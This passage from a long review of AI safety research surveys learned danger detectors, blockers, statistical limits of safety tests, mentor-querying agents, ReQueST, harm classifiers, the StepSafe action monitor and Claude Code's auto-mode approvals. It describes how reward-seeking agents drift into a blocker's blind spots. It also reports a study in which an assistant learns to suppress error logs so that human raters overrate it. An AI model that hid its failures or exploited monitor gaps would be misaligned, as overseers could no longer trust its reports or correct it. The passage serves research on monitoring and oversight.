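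These experiments used small networks and are seven years old, but more recent tests of learned constraints have also found many violations. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) compared their method with five earlier ones, including those of Anwar and colleagues and Kim and colleagues. The robots had to follow rules about order, such as staying out of blue areas until they had reached a green one. Cho and colleagues then changed the surroundings, for example by making the room one and a half times as large and moving the coloured areas. In the new settings, the five earlier methods broke the true rule in more than 85.9 per cent of episodes, except for one method that did better on a wiping task but often got stuck at the start.

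Three of the earlier methods also did badly in the training settings, so not all of this was a failure to generalise. They judge each moment separately and cannot express conditions like "until". Cho and colleagues' method, which writes its rule as a logical formula, had the fewest violations. In one navigation task, the true rule kept the agent at least 0.25 units from blue until it came within 0.08 of green, and the learned formula's distances were 0.267 and 0.081. Such a formula applies unchanged to a larger room, though the researchers had first told every method which measurements mattered.

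Even with this method, a robot that had practised pushing a peg into holes tilted by up to 10 degrees broke the rule in 63.3 per cent of episodes when the holes were tilted by 45 or 90 degrees. A single violation counted against the whole episode, and the agents often disobeyed the learned formula. In a set of examples from all the tasks, Cho and colleagues found that runs obeying the learned formula broke the true rule 7.8 per cent of the time on average. Much of the trouble therefore came from agents disobeying a formula that was nearly right.

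Detectors may also generalise better if they build on a network that has already learned many tasks. *SAFE* (2025) trains a failure detector on the internal activity of a general-purpose robot controller during successful and failed attempts. On tasks left out of its training data, the detector predicted failures better than the alternatives the paper tested.

### New kinds of danger

Some of the clearest recent tests on new kinds of danger involve text. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed whole risk topics from the training data of a classifier that detects harmful requests. In three of four cases, the classifier did about as well on the missing topic as a version trained on all the data.

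This is encouraging, but the topics were probably missing only from the classifier's safety training. A language model has already been trained on text about most ways people harm each other, so a few labelled examples may be enough for it to learn what the labels have in common. A blocker that starts with random weights and receives only screen images lacks this background.

Models seem to be worse at recognising that a danger is new than at recognising that content is dangerous. In *ProGuard* (2025), researchers deleted half the categories from several lists of harms, then asked models whether unsafe content belonged to any remaining category. Older general models such as GPT-4o-mini tended to assign the content to one of these categories even when none fit. A model trained for this task did much better, but the researchers still considered the problem far from solved.

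People's standards can also differ between settings. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that safety classifiers trained on one dataset worked fairly well on three others, but sometimes flagged a lot of text that was labelled harmless in the new dataset. The paper attributes this mainly to different definitions of "harmful". The classifiers may therefore have been right by the definition they had learned.

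### How much does a clean test prove?

Suppose a blocker catches all 120 catastrophes in a test set that it never trained on. If its true miss rate is p and the examples are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)¹²⁰. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/120) ≈ 0.025,

so we can be 95 per cent confident only that the blocker misses no more than about 2.5 per cent of catastrophes. The unsupervised Atari agents of 2017 caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. A blocker with that miss rate would have let through 250 of them.

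If a blocker catches all n catastrophes it is tested on, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/n. Showing that it misses fewer than one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 catastrophes. In Pong, where one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, collecting that many would take 111 hours at the overseer's speed. It would take more than seven years once the agent had learned to stay away from the forbidden zone.

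The limit is also valid only if the examples are independent, and successive frames of a game are not. If the 120 frames came from only 20 approaches to the zone, and the blocker tended to catch either all or none of the frames in each approach, the effective sample size would be 20 and the limit would rise to 14 per cent.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* describes an experiment in which a ball rolled through a maze with fixed walls and one block, which stood in a different place each time. The researchers took one dangerous action from each of 598 recorded episodes, had the filter score them all for danger, and set the threshold at the eleventh-lowest score. This procedure, called conformal calibration, guarantees that a new dangerous action gets through at most 2 per cent of the time. The main restriction is that the guarantee covers only actions drawn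 from the same source as those used to set the threshold. The limit is also an average, so some kinds of dangerous action may get through more often.

On fresh data, a filter that used the planner's compressed view of the maze let through 1.8 per cent of dangerous actions, but 15.3 per cent of those that were dangerous because of the block. The compressed view contained almost no information about the block. The filter still met its 2 per cent target because most collisions were with walls. In a maze where blocks caused most of the collisions, it would miss far more than 2 per cent of dangerous actions.

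A second filter had its own image network, trained only on the safety labels. It let through 2.1 per cent of all dangerous actions and 2.9 per cent of those involving the block. It also rejected about half as many safe actions as the first filter. With the second filter, the planner reached its goal in 72 per cent of the runs where that was possible, compared with 39 per cent with the first.

The recorded actions in this experiment were random, whereas a planner chooses its actions for a purpose. The researchers left it to future work to extend the guarantee to actions that a planner proposes.

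### How reward leads the agent to the gaps

That extension is difficult because an agent that seeks reward changes the very mixture of situations on which someone tested the detector. Suppose that 99 per cent of a beginner's fatal actions are of a common type, of which the blocker misses one in a thousand. The other 1 per cent are of an odd type, of which it misses half. The overall miss rate is

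0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.006,

and the blocker has a 49 per cent chance of passing a test with 120 examples without a single miss.

If dying earns points, as it did in Road Runner, the agent is penalised for each death the blocker prevents and rewarded for each one it misses. Even at the start, 83 per cent of the missed deaths are of the odd type, so the agent's learning rule mostly reinforces those. As the agent gives up the common type and repeats the odd one, the miss rate climbs from 0.6 per cent towards 50 per cent, although neither the blocker nor the game has changed.

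A test with 3,000 examples would have produced about 18 misses, and someone could have checked what they had in common. But if only one in a million of the beginner's fatal actions was of the odd type, no practical test would find it, while an agent that trains for long enough still might. Adding the newly discovered deaths to the training data closes that gap, but the agent may then find another as it explores.

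Reward does not draw the agent towards harm when harm earns no reward, as in Pong. When harm does earn reward, the agent can be drawn towards a harm that a safe set's features leave out, even if the set was built from demonstrations.

### When the agent or the overseer cannot see the difference

Sometimes a detector fails because a safe state and a dangerous one look identical to it. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) consider a car that learned to drive in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, the car cannot represent whether an ambulance is behind it, so it drives on either way. They call a state a *blind spot* if the agent's chosen action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look like that state to the agent.

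An overseer's approvals can't prove that a state isn't a blind spot, however many there are, whereas one objection is enough to prove that it is. If one in 500 of the situations that look the same to a self-driving car contains an ambulance, there is a 55 per cent chance that an overseer will see 300 of them without an ambulance and approve them all.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict blind spots from what the agent can see. This can work only if the fact the agent can't see correlates with something it can, such as an ambulance's size or colour. They tested the classifier in a game where the agent catches falling fruit. Some of the fruit on one side of the screen was bad, and the agent could not tell which. The overseer was a program that objected only to serious mistakes. The table gives the classifier's F1 score in states the overseer had never judged. This score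 combines the share of blind spots found with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Source of the labels | F1 score in unseen states |
|---|---|
| Verdicts on the agent's action in randomly chosen states | 0.70 |
| Corrections while the agent plays | 0.52 |
| Demonstrations, counting every difference from the agent as an objection | 0.27 |
| Demonstrations, with a verdict on each difference | 0.15 |

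A good player moves away from bad fruit, so the demonstrations almost never showed what to do underneath it. Corrections were more informative because they covered the bad positions the agent got into. Random sampling worked best, but the researchers considered it unrealistic because people don't normally give feedback on randomly chosen moments.

Better labels cannot help a detector if none of its inputs are connected with the danger. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows that robot safety filters can produce unsafe behaviour when the compressed state leaves out the feature that determines safety. The first filter in the maze had this problem because its compressed state left out information about the block, even though the camera's view included it. Using a network that kept this information fixed the problem.

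The overseer may also see too little. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studied training in which people compare records of an AI's behaviour and a program learns a reward from their choices. In its example, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages in the log that a person reads. If the log doesn't mention a second program, the person has to guess whether the assistant hid a failed installation or never tried to install it. In one simulation, the person considered these equally likely, and the assistant learned to hide its errors.

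Lang and colleagues proved that something of this kind is bound to happen whenever such training goes wrong because of what people can't see. For any policy, on average,

apparent return = true return + overestimate − underestimate,

where the last two terms measure how far people's impressions are too high or too low. Suppose training produces a policy that looks better than the best one but is really worse. Its apparent return is higher and its true return lower, so either the overestimate must have grown or the underestimate must have shrunk. In the first case, the policy gains by making people think too well of it. In the second, it sacrifices real performance to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with details nobody wants. The theorem assumes that the same state always looks the same to the person.

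More feedback does not necessarily solve the problem. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the person considers both equally likely, rewards of 6 and 6 for the two possibilities lead to the same choices as rewards of 0 and 12, because both pairs average 6. Even unlimited comparisons could not show whether the person minds the suppression. Lang and colleagues also gave the learning program a correct model of the person's beliefs. The assistant then learned the best policy in three of four simulated cases, but in the fourth this ambiguity remained and it kept hiding its errors.

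Their theory concerns comparisons, but the same limit applies to interventions, since an overseer can block only the harms they notice. Lang and colleagues mention combining many low-effort judgments with a few high-effort ones from people who have all the facts. People could also ask the AI about what they cannot see, but nobody yet knows how to ensure its answers are true.

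## Can the agent ask people before it enters unfamiliar states?

A detector classifies every state, even when it has no basis for doing so. An agent could instead ask a person, called a *mentor*, what to do whenever it meets something unfamiliar. Kenton and colleagues proposed that the agent call for help when several trained agents disagree. This is practical only if the agent rarely needs help. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues found conditions under which an agent can ask less and less often and still be almost as safe as its mentor.

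### Why a low average error is not enough

In their model, the agent meets a situation x at each step and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action y has a payoff μ(x, y), which is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe if none has happened before. The chance of surviving all T steps is the product

μ(x₁, y₁) × μ(x₂, y₂) × … × μ(x_T, y_T).

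Learning theory usually adds payoffs instead, and counts an agent as successful if its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. That is a weak standard when the agent can't recover from a single failure. An agent that is safe with probability 0.999 at every step has an average loss of only 0.001 per step, but its chance of surviving 5,000 steps is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance of surviving that long, the risk per step would have to be about one in 500,000.

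Plaut and colleagues therefore define the agent's *regret* as the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's, and they require it to approach zero as T grows. The share of steps on which the agent asks must also approach zero, because an agent that always asks saves no work. The standard is only as good as the mentor, since an agent that matches a reckless driver will crash too. The researchers suggest that it may be better not to automate a task if no available mentor is almost always safe.

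### How rare questions can end in disaster

Without further restrictions, these two requirements conflict. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of time steps on which the agent asks for help goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1. This means the agent is almost certain to fail in a situation that the mentor would be certain to survive.

Suppose every situation is a random point on a line from 0 to 1, and there are two actions. The line is divided into 10,000 sections, and a coin toss has decided which action is safe in each one. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle, where it is fatal one time in 20,000. The mentor knows which action is safe in every section.

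An agent that takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. Elsewhere it can only guess, so it chooses wrongly about 450,000 times. Each wrong choice has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of being catastrophic, so the agent's chance of survival is about e^(−450,000/40,000), or 1 in 77,000.

No single guess was very dangerous. The agent fails because there are more sections than questions, and it learns nothing about the next section from an answer in this one. There must also be fewer sections than steps, because in the proof the danger rises only gradually with distance from a section's edge. With a million sections, the danger would stay so low that even an agent that guessed everywhere would survive 88 per cent of the time.

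### When asking works

The example needs a mentor whose behaviour could follow any pattern of 10,000 coin tosses. Plaut and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A finite VC dimension, the measure of flexibility in the fear model's error bound, is enough if the situations do not cluster too tightly. If an adversary can choose the situations freely, the class needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best possible learner.

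They also assume *local generalisation*, which means that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar one. If m(x) is the mentor's action in x, the condition is

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

With L = 0.1 and two situations 0.02 apart, using the mentor's action from one in the other changes the chance of survival by at most 0.002. The coin-toss example satisfies local generalisation with L = 1, so the agent also needs a learnable class. A learnable class alone is not enough, because if any departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, the agent would have to make no mistakes. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent that rarely asks cannot avoid all mistakes.

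With both assumptions, a fairly simple algorithm works:

1. Start with a list of candidate policies and give them equal weights.
2. On randomly chosen steps, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. On other steps, pick a policy at random in proportion to the weights and see which action it proposes.
4. Search the mentor's earlier answers for the same action in a similar situation. If there is one within a set distance, take the action. Otherwise ask.

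In step 4, a car that is about to overtake needs a similar case in which the mentor overtook, not one in which the mentor held back.

The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. If each situation is described by a single number and the run lasts a million steps, the formulas give roughly 100 mistakes, each of which lowers the chance of survival by at most 0.0001 × L. The total regret is then about 0.01 × L, and the agent asks about 100,000 questions. These figures leave out constants and logarithms.

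For a simpler case, Plaut and colleagues give a bound with explicit constants. Suppose the situation is the gap to the car in front, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the mentor brakes whenever the gap is below some threshold. A second algorithm divides the scale into short intervals and asks the mentor once in each. When it has used an interval often enough, it splits the interval in half and asks in the half where it has not yet asked. With L = 1, an agent that takes a million steps can keep its chance of survival no more than 4 percentage points below the mentor's while asking at most 50,000 questions.

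### When the agent's choices lead somewhere else

The 2024 model compares the agent with the mentor in the same situations, so it doesn't account for how the agent's own actions led to those situations. If the agent turns onto a mountain track in winter, the model compares the agent's driving with how well the mentor would have driven on that track, even if the mentor would not have gone there.

In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to environments with irreversible changes. They now measure the difference in total reward between two separate runs from the same starting point. If the agent chooses Hell in the "Heaven or Hell" puzzle and its mentor chooses Heaven, the difference grows by almost a full point at every later step.

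The proof has three stages. The first takes an ordinary learning algorithm that is given the correct action after every step, and adapts it to work when it is given the correct action only on randomly chosen steps. The second adds the rule about asking in unfamiliar situations, which produces an algorithm that avoids catastrophe. The third shows that this algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

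The last stage works because the algorithm never observes the payoffs, just as people see whether a crash happened but not how likely it was. The algorithm's behaviour cannot depend on the payoffs, so the guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. The proof can therefore use payoffs that represent the chances of moving to particular states. The guarantee then keeps the agent in much the same states as the mentor, so the agent earns much the same reward.

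If n numbers describe a situation, the average loss of reward and the share of questions both shrink roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table, which again leaves out constants, shows how long a run must be for the guaranteed share of questions to fall to 1 per cent.

| Numbers describing a situation | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 10⁴⁴ |

At one step per second, 10¹² steps take about 32,000 years, and a camera image contains thousands of numbers. The bounds are for the worst case, so a real task might need far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are weak when n is large, and they suggest starting the agent with recorded examples so that it doesn't have to cover everything by asking.

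The model also assumes that the mentor answers before the agent acts. A surgeon can often pause to wait for an answer, but a car at 20 m/s travels 40 metres in the two seconds a distracted driver takes to respond.

### Where does the measure of similarity come from?

An agent of this kind learns that the mentor braked in one place and infers that braking is probably safe in a similar place, but it never learns what a catastrophe is. It would behave identically whether the mentor had braked for a child, a cardboard box or a speed camera. It learns even less about human values than it would from a blocker's labels, which separate unacceptable actions from acceptable ones. The mentor's braking doesn't show whether steering round the obstacle would also have been acceptable.

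The algorithm's advantage is that nobody has to define a catastrophe, but its measure of similarity still has to reflect judgments about what matters.

In an example from Plaut and colleagues, X-ray spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a distance measure based on size alone would be misleading, and a better one would treat the two spots as far apart. The agent does not need to know how the measure works, only how far the present case is from the nearest relevant earlier one. But the algorithm relies on this distance being exactly right, which the researchers compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Building such a detector remains a major open problem.

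The knowledge missing from the X-ray example is medical, but in other cases it concerns what people value. Suppose a mentor lets a street-cleaning robot remove a heap of old blankets. The robot then finds a similar heap that holds everything a homeless person owns. If people would consider removing it a catastrophe, the same action is safe for the first heap and certain to be catastrophic for the second. If the distance between the two heaps is 0.01, L has to be at least 100, and the guaranteed limit on regret is proportional to L. If the robot's description of the world leaves out ownership, the distance is zero and no value of L is large enough.

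A designer who doesn't know what people care about could record more features as a precaution. Separating two situations that people regard as equivalent only adds extra questions. But each new feature can increase n, and the table shows how quickly the number of questions grows with n. The designer therefore also needs to know what people don't care about, so as to leave it out.

### Replacing similarity with a list of possible worlds

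Two earlier approaches don't use a measure of similarity. Their agents start with a list of ways the world might work, give each a probability and update the probabilities with Bayes' rule.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor. The advisor never takes an action that ruins the agent's long-term prospects, and takes the best action with at least some small probability. The advisor may otherwise be quite erratic. For example, an advisor who acts at random meets these conditions in an environment where every action is safe.

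The agent regularly picks a hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never does anything ruinous. If not, the agent lets the advisor choose.

Suppose that one of two valves empties a spacecraft's fuel tank and the agent doesn't know which. An advisor who never empties the tank will open only the harmless valve, so the agent can tell which valve is harmless after seeing the advisor open it once.

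Kosoy's agent can do better than its advisor, because its regret is measured against the best possible policy. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the regret bound shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of questions grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Planning 10,000 times further ahead therefore takes about ten times as many questions and cuts the regret bound to a tenth. The bound also rises with the number of hypotheses N, roughly as N^(3/2), and the proof requires one of them to be true.

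*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of possible worlds, which can include every world a computer could simulate. Its agent takes the most probable worlds until they account for a fraction β of its belief, such as 95 per cent, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. It asks the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every available policy has a worst case of zero reward. In the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor and almost stops asking.

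Their safety theorem covers any event E that has never happened and that a program of limited complexity could detect. If the list contains the true world, it also contains a twin that is identical until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. No evidence can distinguish the two before E happens, so the twin's probability stays at a fixed fraction c of the true world's. If β is high enough to include the twin, the worst case for causing E is zero reward, so the agent does something else or asks.

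If w is the initial probability of the true world, the chance that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w).

With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, β must be 0.9999999 to keep this chance below 1 per cent. If the mentor acted alone for a while first, the evidence could raise w close to 1, and β = 0.99999 would be enough.

Nobody has to describe E or even recognise it. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor might fail to notice a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, but can still be trusted not to stumble into it because the sequence is so complicated. This is an advantage over blocking, which works only for harms the overseer notices.

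However, the theorem applies to all unprecedented events, so the agent is as reluctant to cause the first cure for a disease as the first leak of a poison. The theorem also doesn't protect against repeating an event that has happened once, perhaps through the mentor's mistake. The calculations are feasible only for very simple lists of worlds, so engineers could at best approximate the agent.

| | What it assumes about the mentor | What it assumes about the world | What it guarantees |
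|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Policy from a known, learnable class | A reliable measure of similarity | Nearly the mentor's reward |
| Kosoy | Never ruinous, sometimes optimal | One of finitely many hypotheses, each with finitely many states | Nearly the best possible reward |
| Cohen and Hutter | One of a list of policies, which may be infinite | One of a list of worlds, which may be infinite | At least the mentor's reward in the long run, and probably no unprecedented events |

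### Asking about imagined situations

These three agents ask only about the situation they are in. People can also judge situations that a program has made up, as in Christiano's scheme with invented transcripts. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces such a method, called ReQueST. A program learns how the environment works from recorded behaviour, then generates imaginary sequences of events. A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and several neural networks learn to predict the labels.

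In each round, the program looks for four kinds of sequence:

- ones on which the networks disagree most
- ones with the highest predicted reward, which may reveal bad behaviour that the networks mistake for good
- ones with the lowest predicted reward, which provide examples of danger
- ones that differ most from those already labelled.

It chooses the sequence τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

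where J is the score for one of these aims, p measures how realistic the sequence is, and λ sets the importance of realism.

Such questions could reveal more about people's values than watching them act. Reddy and colleagues use the example of a conductor who can divert a train. One person wants as few people harmed as possible, and another refuses to harm anyone by diverting the train. They agree whenever the other track has more people on it or the current track is empty. Asking them about an imagined case with five people ahead and one on the other track would reveal the difference, even if the recorded data contain no similar case.

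The experiments were much simpler, and programs simulated the users. In one, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training but close to it in the test. ReQueST learned to recognise all of the unsafe states without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods, in which users gave feedback only on places the agent had visited, recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time.

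The networks at first predicted that going past the goal, towards the trap's corner of the map, would be good. The program therefore asked about that corner, and the answers corrected the mistake before the agent was deployed.

This result is weak evidence about learned models of the world, because the researchers wrote the rules of movement themselves. They also set λ to zero, so the program could query any point on the map as if the agent had jumped there. In a car-racing game with images, sequences generated this freely were incomprehensible, so the researchers had to start them from real images and keep them close to what was possible under the model. The researchers also chose the point value of each label. They subtracted 10 points for an unsafe step on the map but only 1 in the racing game, where a new stretch of road earned 10, so that the car would not be too cautious.

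### Real people and a learned world

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tests ReQueST with human judges and a model learned from video. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena, which it saw from a first-person view. In one version, it could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, with instructions to stay safe. A network trained on their 15,000 recordings learned to predict the next images from the agent's actions. One contractor then spent ten hours watching 700 short clips generated by this network and drawing a curve for each. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and went below zero near the edge. A second network learned to predict the curve's height from an image, and the agent used both networks to plan its moves.

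People therefore spent only 6 per cent of the 170 hours judging what was good or bad, and the rest showing the program how the arena looked and behaved. The agent's performance also levelled off after about 250 clips, so more judgments added little.

An ordinary learning agent collected all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. The ReQueST agent collected two on average. Across arena sizes, the total number of falls with ReQueST was 3 to 20 times lower, and all the falls before deployment were the contractors' own mistakes. Rahtz and colleagues then repeated the whole process without the recordings that contained falls, and the agent was about as safe. It didn't need to see a fall because the contractors had marked the area near the edge as bad.

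In another version, an ordinary agent's reward depended on the distance between two red blocks. That agent learned to push the blocks apart, which gave it a permanently high reward and hid the reward for apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task. It had learned from people that touching the blocks was bad, though it still touched them sometimes.

The method is limited by the accuracy of the video model. If the blocks were not visible in the first image, the model generated them in arbitrary places, so the researchers always started the agent facing them. The model's predictions also did not stay accurate over a whole episode, so the researchers could not use them to check the agent's safety before deploying it. They expected better video models to make this possible.

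People must also be able to recognise danger in a clip, and Rahtz and colleagues warn that future AI systems may find ways of tampering that nobody can recognise. Even an obvious disaster may come without warning. If a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, the cup is safe until the grip opens, so a person sees no danger to label beforehand. Recordings of dropped plastic cups might help, but only if the model can infer from them what would happen to porcelain.

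## Do learned blockers work for language-model agents?

When the agent is a language model that writes code or operates a computer, the judge that approves or stops its commands is usually another language model. The Atari blocker had to learn everything from its labels, whereas a language model's training text already contains the fact that porcelain breaks on stone. The judge's criteria for harm come mostly from its training text and a written policy, so human labels serve mainly to adjust and test it.

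### Classifiers for harmful text

Researchers first tried this on text alone. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, trained a classifier at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to reject story continuations that introduced a physical injury. A generator wrote the continuations, each one sentence long, for short extracts of fan fiction. The classifier learned from about 166,000 examples labelled by contractors. The researchers also paid people to look for its mistakes and retrained it on them.

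They tested four versions on 100,033 new examples, of which 2,447 contained an injury. Each version missed two or three of the injuries. Two misses is a rate of 0.08 per cent, though with so few misses the true rate could be as high as 0.26 per cent. Each version also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences. This hardly mattered, because the generator could try again, and readers liked the accepted sentences about as much as unfiltered ones. A coding agent would be much less useful if its blocker rejected a quarter of its harmless commands.

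Retraining doubled the time that contractors with a search tool needed to find a new mistake, from 13 to 26 minutes. The remaining mistakes more often involved implied injuries. In one of the worst, the text implied that a character's father had died.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used human judgments of harm to retrain a chatbot instead of filtering its output. Labellers marked a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They also ranked pairs of replies by harm and, separately, by helpfulness. For a pair in which reply a is more harmful than reply b, a *cost model* C learned to minimise

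−log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(s_a C(a)) − log σ(s_b C(b)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and s is +1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a harmless one. The first term puts the worse reply higher. The other two push harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below it. The model therefore learns something about how bad a reply is, which a yes-or-no label leaves out.

Training then rewarded the chatbot for helpfulness and subtracted λ times the cost, with λ rising whenever the average cost exceeded a limit. After three rounds, the share of harmful replies on a test set fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent.

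Labellers agreed with each other more often when asked about safety separately (66.53 per cent of the time) than when asked for a single overall preference (61.65 per cent), but they still disagreed about safety in a third of the comparisons. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) adds that ranking forces the cost model to give one of two harmless replies a higher cost, and gives examples of harmless replies that the model scored as unsafe.

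### A monitor that has to step in on time

Whether a command is harmful often depends on what came before it, whereas a reply can be harmful by itself. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that checks every action before it takes effect. The monitor receives the task, the access policy, the history so far and the proposed action. It outputs a short explanation and a decision to continue, ask the user or stop. It also identifies the rule at risk, the agent's error, the likely harm and the source of the problem.

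Its training data mark three points in every unsafe run. The *signal* is the first step at which the risk is visible, the *boundary* is the step that breaks the policy, and the *last preventable step* is the last one at which stepping in still averts the harm. Suppose an agent has to delete old test databases and must not touch customer records. At step 3 it adds the customer database to its list, at step 5 it switches off that database's backups, and at step 6 it deletes it. The monitor's score for each choice depends on the stage:

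| Stage | Steps in the example | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal, or in a safe run | 1–2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal to just before the boundary | 3–4 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Boundary | 5 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | none | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last preventable step | 6 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

A false alarm at step 1 therefore carries the same penalty as letting the deletion through at step 6. A single score for the whole run would be less informative, because a monitor that missed the deletion would also lose credit for correctly allowing step 1.

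During training, the monitor judges each recorded run eight times. The program compares each verdict with the others at the same step:

advantage = own score − average score of the other verdicts.

If two of eight verdicts at step 5 are "stop", one is "ask" and five are "continue", each "stop" has an advantage of 1.57, the "ask" has 0.43 and each "continue" has −0.71. Training makes verdicts with a positive advantage more likely. Safe steps and steps that call for intervention get equal total weight, because about 85 per cent of the steps are safe and would otherwise dominate.

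This comparison provides no training signal when all eight verdicts get the same score. Before this stage of training, at 5 per cent of the sampled steps, all eight were wrong about whether to intervene. A second training signal helps with such cases. The model recalculates the probability of each word in its answer, given the correct label, and training reinforces the words that the label makes more likely.

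A "safe" label doesn't include the reason a suspicious action is harmless, so the model also writes rules based on its own repeated false alarms. The program keeps a rule only if the rule clears at least half of the false alarms it is tested on and clears none of the known violations.

Models also produced the step-by-step labels. GPT-5.6 Luna read each complete run, along with its safe or unsafe label from an existing dataset, and placed the three points. A second model, which saw only the history up to each step, accepted, corrected or rejected the labels. GPT-5.6 also wrote 512 unsafe runs, each paired with a harmless run that is identical up to the boundary and then differs in one detail, such as a permission or a recipient.

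Gu and colleagues tested two sizes of monitor on 4,033 recorded runs from five benchmarks. In the table, StepGuard and ShieldAgent are earlier monitors for agents, and Llama Guard 3 is a general classifier of harmful text. The last three rows are general-purpose models that received the monitor's instructions but none of its training.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs flagged |
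|---|---|---|
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.0% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.0% | 25.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |

StepSafe had the best balance of the two errors among the open models, but it still let through more than a fifth of the unsafe runs. The larger version did almost exactly as well as GPT-5.6 Luna, which had supplied its labels. The general-purpose models did well without special training, which suggests that much of the relevant knowledge comes from their original training.

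A harder test used 327 pairs of runs, each with a safe and an unsafe run on the same task. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model judged both runs correctly in 36.4 per cent of pairs and flagged both as unsafe in 55 per cent. After training, it judged both correctly in 75.5 per cent. The training therefore taught it to tell violations from similar safe runs, not just to recognise risky subjects.

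Here too, the researchers chose how many interruptions to accept for each harm prevented, through the numbers they set in the scoring table. When they raised the reward for correctly continuing from 1 to 1.25, the share of safe runs that the smaller monitor flagged fell from 20.0 to 15.7 per cent, but the share of unsafe runs it missed rose from 27.6 to 32.4 per cent.

### What people approve by hand

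People who use coding agents already make huge numbers of decisions that could serve as labels. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running most commands. Users approved 93 per cent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the agent presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time.

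Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each session included one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

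The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, but the gap is very large. A blocker trained to imitate these testers, as the Atari blocker imitated its overseers, would have learned to let most of the dangerous commands through.

### Error rates of deployed judges

Anthropic's classifier gets its standard from a written policy instead. The policy has more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation or disabling security logs. The classifier reads these rules along with the user's messages and the agent's commands. A quick check flags anything doubtful, and a slower one then reasons about it. Since August 2026 this "auto mode" has been the default on several of Anthropic's plans. Unattended runs in Anthropic's cloud also normally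 start in it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

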